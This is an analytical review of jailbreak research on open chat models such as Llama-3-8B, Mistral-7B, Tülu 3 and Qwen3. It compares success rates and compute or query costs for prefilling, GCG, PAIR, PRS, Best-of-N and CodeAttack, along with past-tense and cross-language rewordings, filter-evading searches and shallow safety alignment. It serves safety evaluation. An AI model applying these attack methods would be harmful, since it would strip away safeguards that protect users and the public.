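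Llama complied about twice as often in Mandarin (24.8%) and Italian (26.6%) as it did with plain English requests. This fits Meta's statement that it had fine-tuned the released models only for English output. Llama's refusals carried over only partly to other languages. It complied with 4.6% of requests in Zulu, but it may also have struggled to understand them or write useful answers in that language.

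The representation attack is the only one in the table that worked better on Llama than on Mistral. Zou and colleagues applied a stronger intervention to Llama, so the difference is hard to interpret. They describe the input embedding attack as an unrealistically strong threat for language models. Prefilling is the most practical of the three, and some commercial services allowed it at the time.

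### A prompt attack that succeeds on Llama

Llama-3-8B-Instruct may be less safe than the table suggests when an attacker can change only the prompt. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) found a much higher success rate with a prompt attack that Zou and colleagues had not included. They ran five prompt attacks against ten open models on 300 HarmBench requests. The attacker could not prefill replies, remove the system prompt or alter the chat format.

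Four of the attacks rarely worked on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. GCG succeeded on 9% of the requests, AutoDAN on 4%, and PAIR on 2%. BEAST, which extends the request with tokens that have high probability under the model, also succeeded on 2%. The fifth attack, a random search called PRS, succeeded on 95%.

PRS places the request inside a handwritten template and adds a sequence of tokens. At each step it randomly changes some of these tokens and keeps the change if it makes the model more likely to begin its reply with a chosen word of agreement. The search needs the model's token probabilities but not its gradients. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion introduced PRS as an adaptive attack on safety-trained models, and the template was an important part of their design. Boreiko and colleagues allowed up to 100,000 steps per request.

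They also let the judge check replies from up to ten points in each search, which gave PRS more chances to benefit from a mistake. In their tests, the judge wrongly flagged 4% of harmless replies. If such errors were independent, ten harmless replies would produce at least one false success about 34% of the time (1 − 0.96¹⁰). Judge errors may therefore have inflated the result, but probably don't account for most of the 95%.

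One of the five attacks on Llama almost always works, but averaging would again hide this. The mean of the five is 22%, close to the 19% from Zou and colleagues' six prompt attacks. Llama's low rates in the earlier experiment depended on which prompt attacks the researchers used and what access those attacks required.

Instead of Mistral-7B-Instruct, Boreiko and colleagues tested Starling-7B-alpha, a chat model that other developers had built from Mistral 7B with further training on preferences. GCG succeeded on 61% of requests, AutoDAN on 69%, PAIR on 51% and BEAST on 16%. The success rates of these four attacks differed widely between Starling and Llama. PRS, the strongest attack, succeeded on 96% of requests, almost the same as on Llama.

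Which model is more vulnerable can depend on the attack. GCG succeeded more often on Llama 2 7B (36%) than on Llama-3-8B (9%), but PRS succeeded more often on Llama-3-8B (95%) than on Llama 2 7B (82%).

The experiment mainly tested how the attacks perform when a filter blocks unnatural text. The filter looks up how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in a large collection of ordinary text and rejects prompts with too many rare pairs. Its threshold was set to accept 99.9% of normal text. With this filter, PRS as originally designed failed on every request to Llama-3-8B, and GCG's success rate fell from 9% to 2%.

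Boreiko and colleagues next changed both attacks to search only among texts the filter would accept. PRS recovered to 80% and GCG to 8%. Testing only against the original attacks would have made the filter look like an almost complete defence.

### Why GCG scored 44.5% in one experiment and 9% in the other

Both research groups ran GCG against Llama-3-8B-Instruct on HarmBench requests, but Zou and colleagues reported a success rate almost five times the other group's. Their rate for PAIR was also higher, at 18.7% compared with 2%. AutoDAN's rates were almost equal, at 3.7% and 4%, but rates this low could not have fallen much.

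The most obvious difference is the system prompt. Boreiko and colleagues gave every model the safety prompt that Meta had written for Llama 2, while Zou and colleagues report no system prompt for these tests. Meta's prompt, reproduced in full in *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024), tells the model to answer safely and leave out harmful, toxic, dangerous or illegal content.

That prompt can cause refusals by itself. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, Llama 2 13B Chat refused to explain how to kill a Linux process when the prompt was in place but answered correctly without it.

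A safety prompt may also weaken the link between GCG's objective and a harmful reply. Boreiko and colleagues noticed that Gemma-7B often produced the agreeing word and then immediately refused, but only with the safety prompt. They do not report this for Llama-3-8B, but it would lower GCG's success rate if it occurred there.

Safety prompts do not weaken every attack, though. Zou and colleagues tested one on a model that combines Mistral-7B with an image encoder. The prompt cut compliance with plain harmful requests from 77.4% to 12.0%, but when they optimised the image to make the model agree, compliance was 91.0% without the prompt and 96.2% with it.

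They found a similar pattern when Llama-3-8B-Instruct could call software functions, such as one for sending email. A safety prompt halved its compliance with harmful requests, from 58% to 29%. When they forced the reply to begin with the name of a function, the safety prompt lowered compliance only from 82% to 78%. PRS also reached its 95% with the Llama 2 safety prompt, so the prompt could explain GCG's low rate, but it did not make the model hard to attack.

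The judge probably explains only a small part of the gap. Both groups used the HarmBench classifier, although Zou and colleagues also checked its verdicts by hand. Boreiko and colleagues compared it with human labels on 2,000 replies and found that it missed 18% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the harmless ones. If the true success rate were 44.5%, a judge with these error rates would report

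0.82 × 44.5% + 0.04 × 55.5% = 38.7%

That is still far above 9%. The labelled replies came from four other models, so the judge could make different errors on Llama-3-8B. But it would have to miss most of the harmful replies to produce such a low rate.

The attack budgets are harder to compare because Zou and colleagues give none for GCG. Boreiko and colleagues allowed GCG 500 steps with 512 candidate texts per step, or at most 256,000 candidates per request, and the search could stop earlier if the agreeing opening became almost certain. A longer search could account for some of the higher rate that Zou and colleagues report.

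The choice of requests is unlikely to explain the lower figure. Boreiko and colleagues left out HarmBench's copyright requests, on which attacks tend to succeed less often, so the omission should have raised their rate if it had any effect. Numerical precision may matter more. They observed that generating replies in batches with a less precise number format could sharply reduce the success of GCG and PRS, and they used a more precise format for the final replies.

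GCG's published results vary widely even for a single model. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) lists five success rates for GCG on Llama-2-7B with AdvBench requests: 88%, 68%, 43%, 33% and 23.7%. This 64-point range is much larger than the 35.5-point gap between the two Llama-3-8B results. The paper suggests that randomness in the search is the likely cause, but the implementations also differed.

The safety prompt seems the most likely single cause of the 9% result, and a longer search by Zou and colleagues could have widened the gap. Repeating GCG on Llama-3-8B with and without the prompt, with the same budget and judge, would settle the question, but neither group did this. Until someone does, 44.5% and 9% are better read as results for two different test settings than as competing estimates of the same property of the model.

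### Later results for Mistral-7B

Mistral AI's third version of the model came with the same warning about moderation, according to The Decoder's *Mistral 7B gets new version with Function Calling*. *Evaluating Mistral 7B Instruct Jailbreak Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that 3,200 ready-made attack prompts from a public collection had an average success rate of 74.2% against this version. The rate was highest for privacy violations (91.0%), child abuse content (87.5%) and politically sensitive material (86.5%).

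The average is almost the same as the 74.8% for the six prompt attacks on v0.2, but this may be a coincidence. The newer experiment used a fixed set of prompts and did not search for ones that worked against the model. Three classifiers voted on whether each reply was a refusal, so a useless or confused answer could count as a success. Zou and colleagues used a judge that looked for the harmful behaviour itself.

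The researchers also sorted the refusals by stated reason. In about 51%, the reason was that the model was unable to help, and in about 49%, that it should not. Claims of inability do not necessarily mean the model lacked the skill, since models often learn to phrase refusals this way.

The study presents its results as evidence of gaps in current safety alignment. A simpler reading for v0.3 is that its maker never claimed to have given it strong safeguards. The high success rate shows that the model remained easy to attack, but it is little evidence of how well dedicated refusal training works.

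The 69.5% success rate that Zou and colleagues report for PAIR on Mistral may also be higher than a typical attempt would reach. It is close to the best result from the nine configurations that Maple and colleagues tried, and well above the average of the nine.

### Other differences between the two models

Most prompt attacks succeed less often against Llama than against Mistral, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of refusal training because the models differ in many other ways. Meta and Mistral AI pretrained them separately, and Jiang and colleagues do not report how much text they used for Mistral 7B. The companies also used different data for instruction tuning, and Meta's much larger effort taught general skills as well as refusals.

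Llama and Mistral differ in ability. In Zou and colleagues' tests, Llama scored 78.6% on a set of school mathematics problems and Mistral 42.9%. Greater ability could make a model harder to attack, because it may be better at spotting a harmful request inside a story, or easier, because it may be better at following a request in code or in another language.

With the same budget, GCG still runs a different search on each model because it chooses replacement tokens from the target's vocabulary. Llama 3's vocabulary is four times the size of Mistral 7B's, which has 32,000 tokens. A larger vocabulary could offer more tokens that work, or make them harder to find within a fixed budget.

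Llama 3 is also newer than Mistral-7B. Meta released it after researchers published GCG and PAIR in 2023, so the company had time to train against both attacks. Boreiko and colleagues suggest that Meta may have included adversarial training, which uses examples of attacks, in the safety tuning of Llama 3.1. If Meta did the same for Llama 3, the model's low rates on familiar attacks may partly reflect training on similar prompts. PRS's 95% success rate would then show that this training helped little against a different search method.

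Meta's safety training did not stop a generic prefilled opening from succeeding on 84.9% of requests. This conclusion does not require a matched comparison, because it holds whatever the rate would have been without the training.

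## How much refusal training raises the cost of an attack

PRS succeeded on 95% of requests to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but it could take up to 100,000 steps per request. Prefilling succeeded on 84.9% with no search. To compare attacks like these, researchers also need to measure how many queries or how much computation an attacker needs to reach a given success rate. Even if an attacker can eventually overcome refusal training, it may still be worthwhile if it makes the attack require more queries or computation than the attacker is willing to use.

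Security engineers call the effort needed to break a system its work factor. They assume the attacker knows how the system works and ask whether the attacker has the resources to break it. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi and colleagues apply this idea to language models. They point out that a test with ten attempts gives the same 100% attack success rate for a model that complies at once and a model that refuses nine times before complying on the tenth.

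### The computation behind each attempt

Ehghaghi and colleagues measure cost in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual additions and multiplications a computer performs. Passing L tokens through a model with N parameters takes about 2NL of them. With fixed rewordings, each attempt requires one reply from the target and one verdict from the judge:

cost = 2 × N_target × L_reply + 2 × N_judge × L_judge

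PAIR adds 2 × N_attacker × L_attacker for the model that rewrites the request. GCG adds about 131 × 2 × N_target × L_search. The factor of 131 comes from running 128 candidate texts through the target at every step and computing gradients, which the researchers count as three more passes.

The researchers then plot a risk-compute curve for each attack and model. It shows the success rate against the average computation per request when the attack is limited to one, two, four, six, eight or ten attempts. An attack stops when it succeeds, so easy requests use less computation. Suppose each attempt takes 10 trillion FLOPs (10 TFLOPs) and the limit is two. If one of four requests succeeds on the first attempt, one on the second and two not at all, the attacker makes seven attempts and uses an average of 17.5 TFLOPs per request for a 50% success rate.

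The main summary figure is the cost of 50% success, which is the average computation used at the lowest limit where the attack succeeds on at least half of the requests. If the attack never succeeds on half, the researchers record the figure as infinite, although this only means that ten attempts were not enough.

The published compute figures are about a quarter of what these formulas give. The paper reports typical lengths of 180 to 320 tokens for replies and 1,800 to 2,200 for the judge's input. At those lengths, one fixed rewording on an 8B model with an 8B judge should take more than 30 TFLOPs, but the lowest figure on HarmBench for such a model is 9.2. GCG's figures are too low by a similar factor. The reported lengths are probably in characters, which would explain the gap because a token covers about four characters. The discrepancy affects the absolute figures but should have little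 effect on comparisons between models of the same size.

### Four checkpoints from one base model

The clearest results come from four versions of Tülu 3 8B: the base model and the checkpoints after SFT, DPO and RLVR. All four have the same architecture and size, so differences in the compute needed for an attack come from training. The researchers attacked each one on 200 HarmBench behaviours and repeated every run with ten random seeds. The table gives the compute needed for 50% success in TFLOPs, with the success rate after ten attempts in brackets.

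| Checkpoint | GCG | PAIR | Fixed rewordings |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Base | 59.3 (100%) | 11.2 (100%) | 9.2 (100%) |
| SFT | not reached (31%) | not reached (42%) | 52.4 (50%) |
| DPO | 521.2 (52%) | 79.9 (75%) | 40.9 (67%) |
| RLVR | 503.6 (54%) | 72.4 (79%) | 25.7 (90%) |

The cost of an attack rose from the base model to the final checkpoint by a factor of about 8.5 for GCG, 6.5 for PAIR and 2.8 for fixed rewordings. On JailbreakBench, a second set of 100 requests that partly overlaps with HarmBench, the factors were 8.2, 7.4 and 3.0.

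The base model usually complied on the first attempt, so the factor by which each attack's cost rose is close to its average number of attempts per request on the final checkpoint. With a limit of ten attempts, the experiment could not have measured an increase of much more than tenfold. GCG averaged about 8.5 attempts, which would be impossible with a limit of eight, so it reached 50% only at the highest limit.

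An attacker would not choose GCG for a base model that complies with a plain request, so most of the 59.3 TFLOPs went to an unnecessary search. If attackers always use whichever of the three methods needs the least compute, an attack takes 9.2 TFLOPs on the base model, 52.4 after SFT, 40.9 after DPO and 25.7 after RLVR. By this measure, attacking the released model takes less than three times as much compute as attacking the base model.

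The SFT checkpoint resisted all three attacks best. The benchmark scores that Lambert and colleagues published for the same models also show average safety falling after SFT. GCG needed too similar an amount of effort against the DPO and RLVR checkpoints to rank them, and their order reversed on JailbreakBench. The difference was much larger for fixed rewordings, which succeeded 67% of the time against the DPO checkpoint and 90% against the RLVR checkpoint.

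Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that DPO overfits to a fixed set of preferences with few examples of attacks, and that RLVR's pass-or-fail rewards deprioritize careful refusals, but they did not test either explanation. RLVR also trains the model to satisfy precise output constraints, and several of the fixed rewordings work by specifying the form of the reply. This could explain why fixed rewordings gained the most at that stage, but it is also untested.

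These results do not separate the effect of the refusal examples from that of the other SFT data. Running the three attacks on the version that Lambert and colleagues trained without the safety datasets would show how much of the fivefold to sixfold increase after SFT comes from learning to refuse.

### A large increase in a small cost

The most compute reported for an attack on any Tülu checkpoint is about 520 TFLOPs. On a graphics card that sustains 100 TFLOPs per second, GCG would need about five seconds to use the 503.6 TFLOPs reported for the final checkpoint, compared with 0.6 seconds for the base model. If the true figures are four times higher, the attacks would take about 20 seconds and 2.4 seconds.

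Real runs are slower because GPUs rarely work at full speed. The researchers report that testing GCG on 200 behaviours took three to ten hours on one NVIDIA L40S, depending on the model, or roughly one to three minutes per behaviour. PAIR and the fixed rewordings took half an hour to an hour for the same 200 behaviours, or 9 to 18 seconds each.

Refusal training therefore made these attacks several times more expensive, but anyone who can rent a graphics card for an afternoon can still afford them. In cryptography, a work factor this low would count as no protection. The calculation leaves out the time and skill needed to set up an attack, which may deter more people than the computing cost does.

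An attacker can also save compute by searching on a smaller model. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran GCG on the smallest Qwen2.5 model, which has half a billion parameters, and sent the resulting text to Qwen3-8B. The attack succeeded on 15% of HarmBench behaviours and 6% of those in JailbreakBench. The success rate soon levelled off, so a longer search on the small model might not have helped much.

In *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (2026), Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran earlier compared four kinds of attack by the computation they used. They too found that attacks that rewrite prompts were more efficient than those that optimise text mathematically. In their model of the results, success rises quickly at first and then approaches a ceiling, so additional computation helps the attacker less and less.

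### Extra safety training on Qwen3-4B

Ehghaghi and colleagues also compared Qwen3-4B with Qwen3-4B-SafeRL. Qwen3-4B is a chat model from the Chinese company Alibaba that already has some refusal training, and the SafeRL version has additional reinforcement learning for safety. These two models differ less than a base model and a chat model do, so comparing them comes closer to isolating the effect of safety training.

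| Attack | Success on Qwen3-4B | Success on SafeRL | Cost of 50% on Qwen3-4B | Cost of 50% on SafeRL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PAIR | 98% | 75% | 31.3 | 44.8 |
| Fixed rewordings | 86% | 83% | 21.2 | 24.5 |
| GCG | 36% | 67% | not reached | 189.0 |

The extra training made the model less vulnerable to PAIR but much more vulnerable to GCG, and it barely changed the success of fixed rewordings. The pattern was the same on JailbreakBench, where PAIR's success rate fell from 96% to 74% and GCG's rose from 28% to 63%. For an attacker who picks the cheapest method, the cost of reaching 50% success on HarmBench rose by only about 16%.

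The researchers attribute the different results for PAIR and GCG to the training data. SafeRL's developers trained it on natural-language attacks like those PAIR produces, whereas GCG finds strings of tokens unlike anything in that data. This would explain why the training did not help against GCG, but not why it nearly doubled GCG's success rate.

Protection also varied by subject. With fixed rewordings, reaching 50% success on SafeRL took about five times as much computation for harassment as for cybercrime. For cybercrime and other illegal activities, the attack's success rate rose more per unit of computation on SafeRL than on the original model. Ehghaghi and colleagues suspect that the safety data covered some subjects much more thoroughly than others.

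### What ten attempts leave out

The ten-attempt limit is especially restrictive for GCG, which normally improves its text over hundreds of steps. Here it could test at most 1,280 candidate texts per request, while Boreiko and colleagues allowed 256,000, or 200 times as many. The 31% success rate on the SFT checkpoint therefore comes from a very short search, and a longer one would probably succeed more often.

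None of the three attacks was adaptive, meaning designed with knowledge of the particular defence it faces. Ehghaghi and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks would probably lower their estimates of robustness. They cite Nasr and colleagues (2025), whose adaptive attacks got past 12 published defences with success rates above 90%, although the papers introducing those defences had reported rates near zero. PRS, which uses a handwritten template, is an example of an adaptive attack on Llama-3-8B. Much of the effort went into designing it, and later attackers can reuse that work.

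The judge, a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, also introduces errors. It received the rewritten request instead of the original, and PAIR's rewriting can drift from the harmful goal. In one of the paper's examples, a request about downloading pirated files had become, by the tenth attempt, a question about sharing open-source software. The target answered that harmless question, and the judge recorded a success. Mistakes like this make PAIR appear to require less effort than it does.

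Some attacks also succeeded through repetition. One reworded request failed on the second attempt and succeeded on the tenth, with no change to its text. Part of the measured effort therefore comes from repeating a request until the model happens to comply.

### Counting queries instead of computation

In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) count target calls, the number of replies an attack requests from the target. They record calls to the attacker's own model separately. They argue that computation is the wrong unit for attacks on models that someone else runs, because outsiders usually cannot tell how many FLOPs a commercial model uses. Such attackers also face query limits, and the company may close their accounts if they send too many suspicious requests.

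How GCG and PAIR compare on Tülu depends on whether effort is measured in calls to the target model or in computation. On the final checkpoint, they needed a similar number of calls per request to reach 50% success, roughly 8.5 for GCG and 6.5 for PAIR, but GCG used seven times as much computation. Computation is the better measure for someone attacking a downloaded copy of Llama-3-8B, because nobody limits their queries. Target calls matter more for a customer of a company that hosts the same model.

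He and colleagues tested 11 attacks with up to 100 target calls per request, ten times the limit in the Tülu experiment. On the 200 standard HarmBench requests, these were some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Attack | Success within 100 calls | Average target calls per request |
|---|---:|---:|
| AutoDAN | 29.5% | 77.6 |
| PAIR | 79.5% | 28.5 |
| TAP | 91.5% | 16.2 |
| Best-of-N | 96.0% | 27.4 |
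| ReNeLLM | 99.0% | 2.5 |

ReNeLLM uses a language model to reword each request and place it inside another task, such as completing a piece of code. It needed very few replies from the target but many calls to the attacker's model, because it checks and rewrites its prompts before sending them. PAIR made fewer calls to the attacker's model and more to the target. Which attack is cheaper depends on which calls the attacker has to pay for.

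The call limit also changed which attack succeeded more often. With five calls, TAP succeeded on 60.5% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Best-of-N on 43.5%. With 100 calls, Best-of-N succeeded on 96.0% and TAP on 91.5%. Some of Best-of-N's gain may come from judge errors, which inflate its success rate more than those of other attacks.

Simple methods also did well here. CodeAttack disguises a request as a programming task with one of eight fixed templates. A single template succeeded on 62% of requests with one call each, more than PAIR or Best-of-N achieved in their first ten calls. The eight templates together succeeded on 95.5%. An attacker who knows about such templates can attack this model with almost no compute, however much a GCG search would take.

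He et al. did not test a version of Llama without refusal training, so we cannot tell how much that training raised the number of calls an attack needed. Their results do show that ten calls are too few to judge how well a model resists a persistent attacker.

### How success grows with repeated attempts

Best-of-N makes the link between attempts and success easy to study because it only sends altered copies of a request, without adapting to the replies. The model complies with some requests on almost every attempt and with others once in thousands of attempts. The easy requests succeed early, so later attempts go to the hard ones and succeed less often.

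*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) modeled how the attack success rate (ASR) grows with the number of attempts N as a power law, −log(ASR) = aN^(−b), where a and b are constants fitted to each model. The researchers used it to forecast success rates from a tenth of the samples.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, derived a similar law from the differences between requests. They assume that the chances of success follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves over the range from 0 to 1. For large N, the share of requests on which the attack has not yet succeeded then shrinks in proportion to N^(−α). The constant α is small when many requests have a chance of success close to zero. If researchers have measured the success rate after n attempts, they can estimate it for a larger number N:

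ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

For example, if an attack succeeds on 80% of requests after 100 attempts and α is 0.5, the formula predicts success on 93.7% after 1,000 attempts. With that α, halving the share of requests on which the attack still fails takes four times as many attempts.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 HarmBench requests with three attacks, two target models and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler estimate was off by 12 points, because it put the chance of success at zero for any request where all 100 attempts had failed.

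Randomly changing letters and capitalisation took 484 attempts per request to reach 95% success against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. After 1,000 attempts, the success rate was 97.6% when scored by the HarmBench classifier and 88.0% when scored by another judge. Attackers can reduce the number of attempts by first training a language model to write the attacks. ADV-LLM, which was trained to write text that defeats Llama-3-8B-Instruct when added to a request, succeeded on 94.4% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct within 20 attempts. The training takes compute up front, but attackers can reuse the model for every later request.

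Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the power law, under which the exponent α should stay constant as an attack continues. In experiments on 400 AdvBench requests, α rose from about 0.1 after two attempts to above 2 after several hundred. A forecast that assumes a constant exponent can therefore make a model look harder to attack than it is. Biroli instead assumes a log-normal distribution, which has fewer extremely resistant requests than a Beta distribution. Fitted to 100 altered versions of each request and tested on up to 10,000, this method was more accurate than that of Feng and colleagues. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its estimate of the share of remaining requests was typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.9 for theirs.

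Biroli also compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B. For a typical request, the fitted chance of success per attempt was about 49% on the base model and 1.2% on the tuned one. At those rates, an attack would take roughly two attempts on the base model and 80 on the tuned one, a far larger increase than the Tülu experiment could have detected.

But this fortyfold difference is hard to interpret. Biroli's main experiments added random noise to the numbers that represent the request inside the model. Biroli varied the amount of noise between models so that typical success rates would fall between 1% and 5%, so the tuned model's 1.2% partly reflects that choice. The judge was also unreliable. When people checked replies from a smaller Qwen model, they agreed with only 14% of the judge's verdicts that a reply was harmful.

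The variation between requests is more informative, although the noise could affect it too. On the base model, the chance of success ranged from about 35% for a fairly hard request to 67% for a fairly easy one (one standard deviation either side of the average, on a logarithmic scale). On the tuned model, it ranged from 0.2% to 7%. Training seems to have made some requests far harder to attack than others. The effort needed for 50% success is a poor guide to the hardest requests, which might still take a determined attacker hundreds of attempts.

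Researchers also disagree about what happens in very long attacks. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) reports that success grows slowly with repeated sampling alone but exponentially when the attacker injects adversarial text into the prompt. Biroli saw a similar change in long attacks without injected text and traced it to the size of the test set. Once only the hardest request is left, the curve follows that request's chance of success and becomes exponential. This explains Biroli's data but does not rule out a separate effect from injected text.

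### Do refusal examples protect against different requests?

The effort an attack takes also depends on how well refusals carry over from the training examples to other wordings. If they carry over poorly, an attacker needs only one kind of rewording that the developer overlooked. SafeRL's results are consistent with this, since training on natural-language attacks helped against PAIR but not against GCG.

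A small change in wording can be enough to get past refusal training. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024) found that models which refused a harmful request often answered it when it was rephrased as a question about the past. The paper attributes this to refusal training examples that rarely include the past tense. Adding past-tense examples to the fine-tuning data fixed the problem, but developers can only add examples for weaknesses they already know about.

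The paper also states that refusals carry over well between languages, because models represent the same concept similarly in each. In the results in the previous section, however, Llama-3-8B complied about twice as often in Mandarin and Italian as in English.

*AttentionSwitch* (2026) found much better generalisation with a different kind of training. The method leaves most of the model unchanged and learns which attention heads (the components that pass information between tokens) to strengthen or weaken. When all the harmful training examples were plain requests, the protected model still rejected 96.4% of attacks on average. Adding handwritten attacks and GCG text to the training data raised this only to 96.6%. Over-refusal was about 10% in both cases.

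Plain requests can therefore contain enough information to train a defence against disguised ones. Ordinary refusal fine-tuning may not use them as well, because it changes the model's weights by training it to produce particular replies. The rejection rate for a fixed set of attacks also doesn't measure how much more effort an attacker would need to find one that works.

Paul Wang presented a more direct test, *On distance-dependent jailbreak refusal training* (2026), at a seminar in May. Wang fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to refuse selected attack prompts, then measured how refusal changed with distance from those examples. Distance is how far apart two prompts are in the model's own numerical representation. From more than 80,000 examples, Wang selected 47 prompts with many close neighbours and 2,999 test prompts at varying distances. If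 refusals fade quickly with distance, developers would need examples of nearly every kind of rewording, but if they fade slowly, a few well-chosen examples would protect against many rewordings. Wang does not appear to have published a paper on this yet.

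## Shallow alignment: protection in the first few tokens

In Zou and colleagues' tests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with few plain harmful requests, but with most of them once the researchers fixed the opening words of its reply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation for such gaps. The paper calls a model's safety alignment shallow if training has changed the base model's probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of the reply, by just enough to produce a basic refusal. A model with deep alignment can still refuse after its reply has begun harmfully.

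Their argument has four steps:

1. Safety training changes a model mostly at the first few tokens of its reply.
2. Past those tokens, the model continues a harmful reply much as its base model would.
3. Many attacks succeed by changing how the reply opens.
4. Training that reaches further into the reply should therefore make a model harder to attack.

Qi and colleagues worked with Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B because they considered these models' safety training closest to that of leading commercial systems. Other groups have since repeated parts of the work on Llama 3.1, but very little of it on Mistral-7B.

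### Two models with the same score

Let h be a harmful reply to a request x, and let h₁ be its first token. The probability of the reply splits into two factors:

p(h | x) = p(h₁ | x) × p(rest of h | x, h₁)

Suppose that someone asks for malware and that h₁ is a word of agreement. The model opens with that word once in a thousand attempts, and then writes the malware nine times out of ten. The probability of a harmful reply that starts this way is 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009, so a tester who sends plain requests would almost never see one. But if an attacker forces the model to start with h₁, the probability rises to 0.9.

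A different model might open with the same word 3% of the time and then write the malware in only 3% of those cases. Its total probability of writing the malware is also 0.0009, but forcing the first token raises that only to 0.03. Testing with plain requests would not distinguish the two models, and training that only lowers the total probability does not favour the safer one.

An attacker can fix more than one token, so Qi and colleagues want the model to assign low probability to the rest of a harmful reply after its first k tokens, for every k up to some large number.

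### Where a chat model differs from its base

To find out where training had changed a model, Qi and colleagues compared the base and chat versions one token at a time. They gave both versions the same request and the same part of a harmful reply, then looked at the probabilities each version assigned to the next token. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two such sets of probabilities are:

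KL = Σ p_chat(v) × log( p_chat(v) / p_base(v) ), summed over every possible next token v

The divergence is zero when the chat model and the base model give every token the same probability, and it grows as the chat model gives more probability to tokens that are unlikely under the base model. With only two possible tokens, the divergence is about 1.8 if the chat model splits its probability 90 to 10 and the base model splits it 10 to 90. It falls to about 0.02 if the splits are 55 to 45 and 45 to 55.

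The requests came from HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions covering 11 kinds of misuse. A jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo generated the harmful replies. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones.

Qi and colleagues also showed that changing the opening of a reply is enough to make a model look safe. The chat version of Llama-2-7B began 96.1% of its replies to HEx-PHI with one of two stock refusal phrases. The researchers started the base model's replies with similar phrases, although that model had no refusal training. An apology alone cut the share of harmful replies from 68.6% to 14.4%, and an apology followed by "but I cannot" cut it to 2.1%. For the Gemma base model, the share fell from 85.4% to 14.1% and 1.0%, respectively. These models had already learned during pretraining that text starting with a refusal usually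 continues as one.

This experiment proves that the shortcut exists, but only the divergence measurements suggest that real safety training uses it. Those measurements compare a chat model with its base, so they also include the effects of other post-training, such as training in tone and layout. Qi and colleagues cite earlier work by Lin and colleagues, who found that the difference between base and chat models also fades along replies unrelated to safety. Some of the concentration in the first few tokens may therefore come from chat training in general. Measuring the divergence between the two versions of Tülu 3 8B, trained with and without the safety datasets, would isolate the effect of the refusal examples.

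Fine-tuning experiments provide better evidence. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, its rate of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six updates, and its token probabilities changed most at the start of the reply. They then repeated the fine-tuning with a strong penalty on changes to the probabilities of the first five tokens and a weak penalty for later tokens. The final rate of harmful replies was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the penalty. For Gemma, the rates were 1.9% and 81.6%. Protecting the first five tokens preserved most of the refusal behaviour, which strongly suggests that much of it depends on those tokens.

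*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found the same decline in Llama-3.1-8B. The divergence between its base and chat versions was about 1.8 at the start of the reply and about 0.5 later on. But 0.5 is still far from zero. In the two-token example, it means that one model prefers a token by roughly three to one and the other prefers the alternative by the same margin.

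Bach and colleagues also examined which tokens the base model favoured more than the chat model did. Most were punctuation, formatting and common words, so the divergence partly measures style. The analysis compared the Llama-3-8B chat model with the base model from the next release, Llama 3.1, so some of the differences may come from the mismatch. Neither group measured the divergence on Mistral-7B.

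### What the model does after a forced opening

If the chat model and its base are nearly the same past the opening, forcing a harmful opening should bring back the base model's behaviour. Qi and colleagues tested this by prefilling replies with the start of a harmful answer. Without prefilling, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave almost no harmful replies. Prefilling 5 tokens raised the success rate to 42.1%, and 10, 20 and 40 tokens raised it to 51.5%, 56.1% and 57.0%, so most of the increase came from the first five tokens.

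These rates approach the base model's 68.6% on plain requests, but the comparison favors the theory because the base model was tested without a harmful opening. With one, its rate might be much higher. Llama 2's training may therefore still have some influence after the opening, even if not enough to stop most harmful replies.

Xue, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning*, ran one short test on all three families discussed here. They prefilled six tokens of the reply to AdvBench requests and scored the results both by matching refusal phrases and with a language model trained as a judge.

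| Model | Success by word matching | Success by trained judge |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama-2-7B | 29.8% | 27.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.1% | 22.9% |
| Mistral-7B, first version | 92.5% | 95.4% |

Mistral-7B is the most vulnerable model under both measures, but Llama-3.1-8B appears far more vulnerable than Llama-2-7B under one and slightly less vulnerable under the other. Xue and colleagues attribute this discrepancy to different thresholds for counting a reply as harmful. Mistral's result is weak evidence about shallow alignment because the model had less protection that a forced opening could remove.

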